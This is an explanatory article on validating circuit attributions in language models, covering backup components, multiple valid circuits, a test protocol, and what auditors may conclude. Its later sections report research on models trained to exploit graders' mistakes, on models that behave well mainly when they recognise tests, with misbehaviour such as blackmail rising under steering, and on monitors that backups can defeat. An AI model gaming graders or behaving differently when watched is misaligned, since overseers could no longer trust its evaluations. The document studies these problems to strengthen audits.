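The equivalence test considers only how often the circuit scores above the model, so a circuit that always scores 0.01 logits above the model fails, while one that is 3 logits too high on half of the prompts and 3 too low on the rest passes. The independence test would pass a circuit whose ablation left a constant half of the behaviour on every prompt. The null hypothesis in both tests is that the circuit is good, so using too few prompts makes it easier for a circuit to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the tests miss a bad circuit.

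The minimality test removes connections one at a time, so it can flag backups as unnecessary. But Shi and colleagues also removed connections cumulatively, starting with the least important, and could remove about half of the date-range circuit and a fifth of the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Those connections are not needed to reproduce the behaviour, although some could still be needed for completeness.

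Shi and colleagues' more flexible tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. The circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to show, at the 5% significance level, that it beats more than 90% of random circuits. The IOI and date-range circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The induction and documentation circuits beat random circuits containing 30%.

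Ablating any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size from outside that circuit. When the random sets came from the whole model, ablating the documentation circuit no longer did clearly more damage than ablating them. For IOI and the date-range task, ablating the circuit had a larger effect than ablating the whole model when the replacement values came from matching prompts, but not when they were zeros. The IOI result agrees with the necessity of 1.29 calculated earlier for the IOI heads. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

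### Consistency and specificity across six tasks

A circuit can beat random sets because it contains parts that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani therefore compared circuits for different tasks in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and in Qwen3-4B. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

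They scored the units with integrated gradients and with relevance patching, which modifies the backward pass to approximate real ablations more closely. The earlier comparison of heads and neurons used integrated gradients. The full results are:

| | Heads and MLP layers, integrated gradients | Heads and MLP layers, relevance patching | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, relevance patching |
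|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: median share of a prompt's circuit that lies in the task circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity relative to the random control | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average accuracy it loses when the other tasks' circuits are ablated. The definition of specificity used so far instead keeps the circuit fixed and compares the effects of ablating it on different behaviours. The two comparisons give the same average over all tasks if the losses are on the same scale.

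Consistency and necessity don't always go together. The head and layer circuits for Boolean logic were consistent but had low necessity, partly because some models were not much better than chance at the task even before ablation. Neuron circuits had low consistency but were necessary for most tasks. IOI was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

For the Gemma models, the high consistency of the larger units partly results from circuit size. Each prompt's circuit contains about 24 units, most of them MLP layers. Any two sets of 24 drawn from 26 layers share at least 22, so such circuits will look alike whatever the task. Ablating most of the MLP layers is also likely to damage every task. Circuit size can't explain the whole result, because the gap was also close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits contain many more heads.

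Li and Subramani looked for task-specific parts within circuits that were not task-specific as a whole. They divided each pair of task circuits into shared units and units found in only one of the two, including only units selected on every prompt. Ablating the shared units did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the units found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating the units found only in a task's own circuit damaged other tasks about as much as that task, or more.

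The scoring method affected the circuits more than the task did. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and layers had an average overlap of 0.23 (shared units divided by all distinct units in the two circuits). With integrated gradients alone, circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Two teams may therefore report different circuits just because they used different methods.

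All the models have at most 4 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involves several steps or longer answers. Larger models might have circuits that are both consistent and specific.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

More than one circuit may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran each of its circuits with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly.

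They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. On average, each circuit had 536 interpretations consistent with its activity, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons whose activity could be swapped in step with the algorithm's variables. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. The same network therefore supported different answers about both where the computation happens and what it is.

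The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate how much disagreement would remain after a full set of tests. Méloux and colleagues required each circuit to reproduce the answers, but not to be necessary or minimal, so two circuits that differ only by a dispensable connection are counted separately. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove many duplicates, but they report that selecting for simplicity did not leave a single explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation.

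Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour or allows someone to control it, and several explanations can do that. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour may be satisfied with any circuit whose ablation reliably does so, but someone who claims to have found the algorithm the model uses needs to rule out the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to account for the parts of the model they leave out and to pass several kinds of test. They accept that large transformers may behave differently from their toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear should explain why.

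### Different circuits, one mechanism?

Different lists of components might also be incomplete descriptions of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues make this argument with 75 circuits from five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters). In their copying task, the model sees a random sequence of words, then the first five words again, and has to produce the word that followed them in the original sequence. The five test conditions were four groups of words, from rare to common, and a mixture of all four. For each condition, they searched for a circuit three times, with new words and prompts each time.

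Circuits from different word groups overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same group (0.366 versus 0.385 in the largest model, and 0.763 versus 0.795 in the smallest). Most of the variation came from repeating the search. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections found for a word group appeared in all three runs. Yet a circuit from one run worked about as well on another run's prompts as on its own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

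Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences between word groups had a function:

- Connections selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that separated the strictly shared connections from the full circuits, in every model except the smallest.
- Connections selected for only one condition did nothing by themselves. Added to the strictly shared ones, they raised accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own.
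- When the researchers replaced the model's internal state on one prompt with its state on a prompt from another word group, the output followed the new state at least 94% of the time, again except in the smallest model.

They call this pattern "phantom specialization". Part of it also appeared in a second task, in which the model chooses "is" or "are" to agree with a sentence's subject. The group-specific connections again helped the other groups nearly as much as their own (94% to 99%). Only one model showed a reliable advantage for the original group, of 0.019 in accuracy.

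They also checked that their method can detect real differences. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the prompt's first token: copy from the prompt, or look up the answer in a memorised table. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and table lookup on MLP layers. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, and circuits for different rules by 0.211. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

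This is good evidence that differences between component lists need not reflect differences in function, but the evidence for a single mechanism is weaker. In the control, the two rules require different answers, so a circuit for one should fail on the other. Detecting two mechanisms that give the same answers is harder, as the XOR network shows. In the experiment that replaced internal states, the best results came from layers near the end of the model, where the state may already contain the answer. The result shows that the model represents answers the same way for rare and common words, but it may still find them in different ways.

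The circuits were also not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. If they are right, the common-word circuits omit connections that the same mechanism needs for harder inputs.

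They describe three possible sources of variation: an unstable search, several small circuits that work equally well, and several independent pathways in the model. Their results support the first two directly. Ablating a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest, so the model is unlikely to contain full independent copies of the mechanism, since another copy would have kept working. The circuits therefore probably share an essential part and differ in which alternative routes they include. Ablating the differing parts of several circuits, first separately and then together, would show whether those parts compensate for each other.

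### Claims about a single prompt

A circuit for a whole task may not explain the answer to a particular prompt. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) search for a separate circuit for each prompt. Because scores from a single prompt are noisy, Wu and Barez also score the connections on nine variants of it, such as paraphrases. This produces ten candidate circuits, and they keep the one that best reproduces the model's output on the original prompt.

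The test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. On average, circuits with 1.3% of the model's connections recovered about 60% of its behaviour on a question. Without the ten candidates, circuits needed about 52% of the connections to recover as much.

The result shows that small circuits can reproduce individual answers, but the selection makes their scores higher than they would be on new data. Each score is the best of ten on the same prompt, and adding candidates can raise this score but not lower it. A fair control would take the best of ten random circuits, and a stricter test would score the selected circuit on a paraphrase of the prompt that was not used in the search.

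Wu and Barez provide some independent evidence. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small strongly preferred a stereotypical pronoun, ablating gender-related features identified in the most faithful of ten circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits, while ablating those identified in the least faithful reduced it by 0.23 logits. For one IOI prompt, 66 of 500 connections appeared in all ten circuits and in the general IOI circuit, so the candidates had a small part in common.

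### How a summary measure can reverse the verdict

In one of Wu and Barez's examples, the usual faithfulness formula gives a high score to a circuit that does not reproduce the model's behaviour. They measured the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On a marketing question, this difference was −0.04 for the intact model, −0.16 for the model with an altered prompt, and 0.10 for the circuit. The formula gives 2.15, calculated from unrounded values, even though the model slightly preferred the wrong answers and the circuit preferred the right one.

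Their alternative measures the distance between the circuit and the model:

1 − |v(N) − v(C)| / |v(N) − v(∅)|, with negative results set to 0.

The measure gives this circuit a score of 0. It penalises a circuit equally for scoring above or below the model. Any circuit whose score differs from the model's by at least the total effect, v(N) − v(∅), gets 0.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has a measure of each kind. One is the average faithfulness across circuit sizes, on which Matryoshka attribution ranks first. The other, circuit–model distance, averages how far faithfulness is from 1, so 0 is best. Suppose two search methods each produce a small, a medium and a large circuit:

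| | Faithfulness of the three circuits | Average faithfulness | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Method Q | 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Q does better on the first measure and P on the second. As with Matryoshka attribution, Q's high scores may come from leaving out components that oppose the right answer. A claim about how the model produces its behaviour should include those components.

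Errors can also cancel across prompts. If a circuit's margin is 2 logits too high on half of the prompts and 2 too low on the rest, its average matches the model's. To avoid this, an analyst can take the absolute difference between the circuit's margin and the model's on each prompt, average these differences, and divide by the average total effect, v(N) − v(∅). Dividing after averaging keeps prompts with a tiny total effect from dominating the result.

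### A test protocol

The following protocol combines these tests. Its thresholds are examples, and an analyst should set stricter ones when more depends on the claim.

1. **Fix the claim and the criteria.** Before searching, write down the choices that define v, the maximum circuit size and the result that would count as a pass on each test.
2. **Split the prompts.** Use one set for the search, another for choosing settings, and a third for a single final test. Bayat Makou and colleagues used 1,050, 225 and 225 prompts. If the claim covers new templates or names, keep some of those for the final test.
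3. **Repeat the search.** Use at least three runs with different seeds and prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend five for models with a billion parameters or more, and suggest keeping the connections that most runs select. This rule can remove backups, however. If each run picks one of eleven interchangeable heads at random, no head is likely to appear in most runs, and the combined circuit will not work. Components that replace each other between runs should therefore go on a list of suspected backups.
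4. **Prepare the comparison groups.** Draw 100 random sets from outside the circuit and 100 from the whole model, matched to the circuit in size, type and depth. Find circuits for at least five other behaviours by the same method, including one closely related to the target.
5. **Freeze the circuit and run the tests once on the final prompts.**

| Test | What to measure | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
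| Faithfulness | Average absolute difference between circuit and model on each prompt | At most 10% of the total effect, and smaller than for at least 96 of 100 random circuits |
| Necessity | Loss when the circuit is ablated | At least 80% of the behaviour, and more than for at least 96 of 100 random sets in each group |
| Specificity | Loss of the target behaviour, less the average loss of the others | At least 0.5, with the target losing more from its own circuit than from any other behaviour's |
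| Completeness | Difference between v(C∖K) and v(N∖K) for 100 random sets K and every suspected backup group | At most 10% of the total effect for 95 of the random sets and for all the suspected groups |
| Minimality | Effect of removing each component, alone and after its suspected backups | In at least one context, larger than the effect of removing a randomly added component |
| Stability | Accuracy of each run's circuit on the other runs' prompts | At least 95% of its accuracy on its own run's held-out prompts |

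The number of prompts limits how small a difference the tests can detect. With 200 prompts, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points on one task would be inconclusive. Each criterion should apply to the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, not just to the estimate.

If the claim requires the circuit to pass every test, the analyst can run each test at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. When the claim is false, there is at least one test the circuit should fail, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test by luck. The analyst does need a correction after trying several circuits on the final prompts and reporting the best one.

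6. **Check the procedure itself.** Run the same code on a small model whose mechanism is known, preferably one with a built-in backup. Then repeat the main tests with a second ablation method, since a circuit's score can depend heavily on that choice.
7. **Report every result,** including failed tests, discarded runs and controls that could not be matched.

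## Deciding what an audit may conclude from a component attribution

After testing a circuit with a protocol like the one in the previous section, an auditor has to state a conclusion that other people will rely on. The same ablations can seem to support five different conclusions, and each needs its own evidence.

| Statement | Evidence it needs | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| These components contribute to the behaviour | Ablating them changes the behaviour more than ablating matched random sets does | Their activity predicts the behaviour |
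| They suffice | With everything else ablated, the circuit matches the model prompt by prompt | A faithfulness near 1 on average |
| The behaviour needs them | Ablating them together removes nearly all of it, and matched random sets do not | A large sum of single removal effects |
| Nothing else carries it | The circuit and the model respond alike to every further ablation, including of groups with suspected backups | A necessity of 1 |
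| Ablating or monitoring them will control it on new inputs | A trial of the actual edit or monitor on new kinds of input, with side effects measured and people trying to defeat it | Any result on the original prompts |

### Why "nothing else carries it" is the hardest to support

This statement covers every component the auditor did not select. A dormant backup among them may have zero removal effect and zero gradient in the intact model. High necessity for the selected components doesn't rule out such a backup either. In "C and (A or B)", for example, an auditor can notice B only by ablating A while C is running.

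Random tests seldom create the conditions that would expose a missing component. Suppose Wang and colleagues had published the IOI circuit without its eight backups, leaving 18 heads. The omission would show most clearly with all three name movers ablated and all four S-inhibition heads running, which happens in only 1 of 128 random subsets. An auditor who tried 300 random subsets and found no discrepancy could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of subsets would reveal one. That would not rule out the omission, because 1 in 128 is less than 1%, and there is about a 10% chance that the 300 would include no such subset.

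A targeted search is more efficient, but the auditor needs to know what to ablate first. When Gong and colleagues ablated the wrong three heads, their ranking of the known backups fell below chance. A backup might also respond to a rare input, such as a trigger phrase, instead of an ablation. An auditor who finds no backup can honestly report that result, along with which groups they ablated and how they searched afterwards, but this doesn't show that no backup exists.

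### Auditing the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit is a good trial case because several teams have tested it independently. Here is how the five statements fare for its 26 heads:

| Statement | Published evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| They contribute | Ablating Shi and colleagues' version of the circuit did more damage than ablating random sets | Survives for the group |
| They suffice | Faithfulness was 87% for Wang and colleagues and 61% for Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Survives only as "most of the behaviour", with the ablation method named |
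| The behaviour needs them | Ablating them cost 1.29 times as much as ablating every head | Survives for the group, not for each head |
| Nothing else carries it | Ablating the other 118 heads cost 1.44 logits out of 3.68 | Fails |
| Ablating or monitoring them gives control on new inputs | The main tests used a small set of sentence templates | Not shown |

"Nothing else carries it" fails even though the other heads cannot do the task alone, because they still contribute while the circuit is running.

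An auditor could sign a statement like this: "In GPT-2 small, on these templates and with the MLP layers running, the preference for the correct name depends on these 26 heads as a group. Other heads also contribute."

Monitoring and ablation need separate tests because backups affect them differently. A monitor that reads the name movers' outputs could work in the intact model despite the backups. If someone ablates the name movers, the backups preserve most of the behaviour, and the monitor detects none of it.

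### Audits that have intervened on internal components

In a 2025 exercise, auditors had to discover a behaviour but did not have to prove where it was located. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*) trained a language model to seek high scores from the models that grade responses during training, even by exploiting the graders' mistakes. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not.

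The exercise compared levels of access rather than interventions. Sparse autoencoder features helped generate hypotheses, but a team could win by naming the objective without showing, by joint ablation or otherwise, which components were responsible for it. The exercise is good evidence that internal access helps auditors find problems, but it provides little evidence about any of the five statements.

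Developers have intervened more directly to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report for a model released in 2025, describes an attempt to measure this effect. The researchers selected 14 directions in the model's activations. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four were differences between activations on contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. They then steered the model away from each direction by subtracting a multiple of it from the activations at every token.

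The researchers used 100 honeypots, which are scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. Without steering, the model mentioned that it was in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Steering away from any of the 14 directions reduced these mentions. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% at most, and for most directions it was between 0% and 5%. As a comparison, they steered away from ten random features, which reduced the mentions less and caused no misbehaviour.

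This comparison makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. However, the random features matched the strength of the ten selected features, not that of the four prompt-based directions, whose strengths varied. The sample was also small. With the same 100 prompts in both conditions, the smallest difference that would be significant at the 5% level is six cases of misbehaviour against none, so most of the directions would not reach significance individually.

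Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, which is a claim that these directions contribute. It was also somewhat reassured that misbehaviour stayed below the roughly 11% of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4. That inference is weaker, because the card reports no test of suppressing several directions together. If either of two directions is enough for the model to recognise a test, suppressing only one may have no effect, as in the OR network.

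Suppressing all 14 features together would add only one more condition, but the steering strength would have to be chosen carefully. If the directions are roughly perpendicular and equally strong, their sum is √14, or about 3.7, times as long as any one of them, and the researchers had already found that excessive steering makes the output incoherent. Scaling each direction to 27% of its original strength would make the sum as long as a single direction at full strength. The comparison should then be with random sets of 14 features, scaled in the same way.

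Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.5 and judged the effect noticeably weaker, but warned that the two sets of experiments were not directly comparable. It again used random features as the comparison and again reported no joint test. In conversations run by an automated auditor, suppressing evaluation awareness raised misbehaviour modestly. Random features had a similar but weaker effect, so some of the increase came from merely disturbing the model. In a blackmail scenario, only the selected directions raised misbehaviour, and only slightly. On tests of deception and sycophancy, random features sometimes changed the scores as much as the selected ones did. Without the comparison with random features, an auditor might have attributed all of these changes to evaluation awareness.

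Even a clear difference from random features can have more than one explanation. For Claude Opus 4.6, suppression mainly increased cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage in which Anthropic considered two interpretations. The model may be more willing to assist misuse when it doesn't suspect a test. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. If so, it would also do this in real use, which means the steering removed a useful safeguard and the test results don't overstate how well the model behaves.

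Steering may also target more than one kind of reasoning at once. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes reasoning in which Qwen3-32B treats a prompt as a test of its abilities from reasoning in which it treats the prompt as a test of its limits. Under every steering condition tested, the model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. Suppressing both kinds together could therefore have a small average effect on compliance even if each kind has a large one.

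Some evidence in recent system cards comes from reading internal states without changing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses one example, the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how far evaluation awareness had shaped the model's behaviour. In 43% of transcripts the score was at least 6 out of 10, meaning that the readouts connected the awareness to a concrete choice. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. A readout can suggest what to ablate, though only an intervention can show how the model would have behaved otherwise.

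In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced work with four organisations. One is the interpretability company Goodfire, whose researchers are embedded at OpenAI and will analyse the internals of its models. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and the primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work proceeds. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

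This scope describes a purpose and makes no claim about particular components. It does not specify comparison interventions or joint ablations. Debugging can be useful without them, since a researcher who follows a wrong lead loses only some time. If OpenAI later cites the work as evidence that a safeguard depends on certain components, it will need the evidence in the first table.

### Locating a behaviour and editing it

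Attributing a behaviour to a component does not necessarily show where to edit it. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for facts in language models. They used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a sentence and measures how far restoring one layer's activity brings back the correct answer. The results did not help in choosing which MLP layer to edit to replace one fact with another.

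Suppose component A adds 3 to the logit of an old answer, and component B, in a later layer, has no effect on the behaviour. Every attribution method correctly gives B a score of 0. Yet an editor can change B's weights so that it adds 4 to the logit of a new answer, which the model then gives instead. A still stores the old fact, so the model may return to the old answer when a differently worded prompt does not activate the edited part of B.

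A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about location. Hase and colleagues noted that many localisation studies had used such edits to validate their results. They added that an edit alone does not show whether success increases with the strength of the localisation, whether editing that component is necessary, or whether that component is the best one to edit. Wang and Veitch (2025) strengthened this criticism in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* by showing that optimised edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as training the whole model.

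Location may still matter for how long an edit lasts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that edits to the components that look up a fact carried over better to other question formats, and were harder to reverse by retraining, than edits to the components that scored highest on the output alone. Many locations can change an answer on the tested prompts, but fewer may remove the information behind it. An auditor assessing an edit should therefore test rephrased prompts and attempts at relearning, whatever the attribution showed.

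### When the weights change

The value function v describes one fixed set of weights, so an attribution computed before fine-tuning is only a hypothesis about the fine-tuned model, though often a reasonable one. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) constructed a steering direction from a model before training it to behave differently in tests. After the training, steering with that direction still suppressed evaluation awareness, and the model behaved as it would in deployment.

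Suppressing a component can shift behaviour in the same direction in two versions of a model but by different amounts. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour rose more than in the final model, and in some cases it exceeded Claude Sonnet 4's rate. An auditor who had examined only the snapshot would have overestimated how much the released model's good behaviour depended on recognising tests. With another model, an auditor could just as easily underestimate this dependence.

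Rechecking an attribution takes much less work than a new search. The values v(N), v(∅), v(C) and v(N∖C) on the new weights give faithfulness and necessity, and a few more evaluations cover the known backup groups. The auditor needs to search again if these results have changed. New backups may have formed even if the results are the same, especially if the developer fine-tuned the model with the original components ablated, since training could then strengthen whatever still produced the behaviour. For sparse autoencoder features, the auditor should also check that the old dictionary still reconstructs the new model's activations.

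### What an audit report should disclose

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside assessors try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by a developer. The five statements can serve as such claims if the report gives readers enough information to check them. At a minimum, it should state:

1. which of the five statements the auditor supports, which they reject and which they did not test
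2. the exact model version, whether it is the one in use, and the version of any feature dictionary
3. the choices that define v, including everything that stayed active during the ablations
4. how the auditor chose the components and the strength of any steering, and how many alternatives they tried
5. every comparison intervention, how closely it matched the main one, and its result
6. every group ablated jointly, the loss for each, and the suspected backups that the auditor did not test
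7. the effects on other behaviours, and the results on new kinds of prompt
8. which changes to the model would require a retest
9. who ran the experiments, and what the developer withheld or removed from the report.

Confidentiality need not prevent an auditor from disclosing which components were not tested together. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement with OpenAI under which Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions. Under the same arrangement, an interpretability auditor could withhold the identity of a sensitive feature while still reporting that nobody had tested it together with its likely backups.
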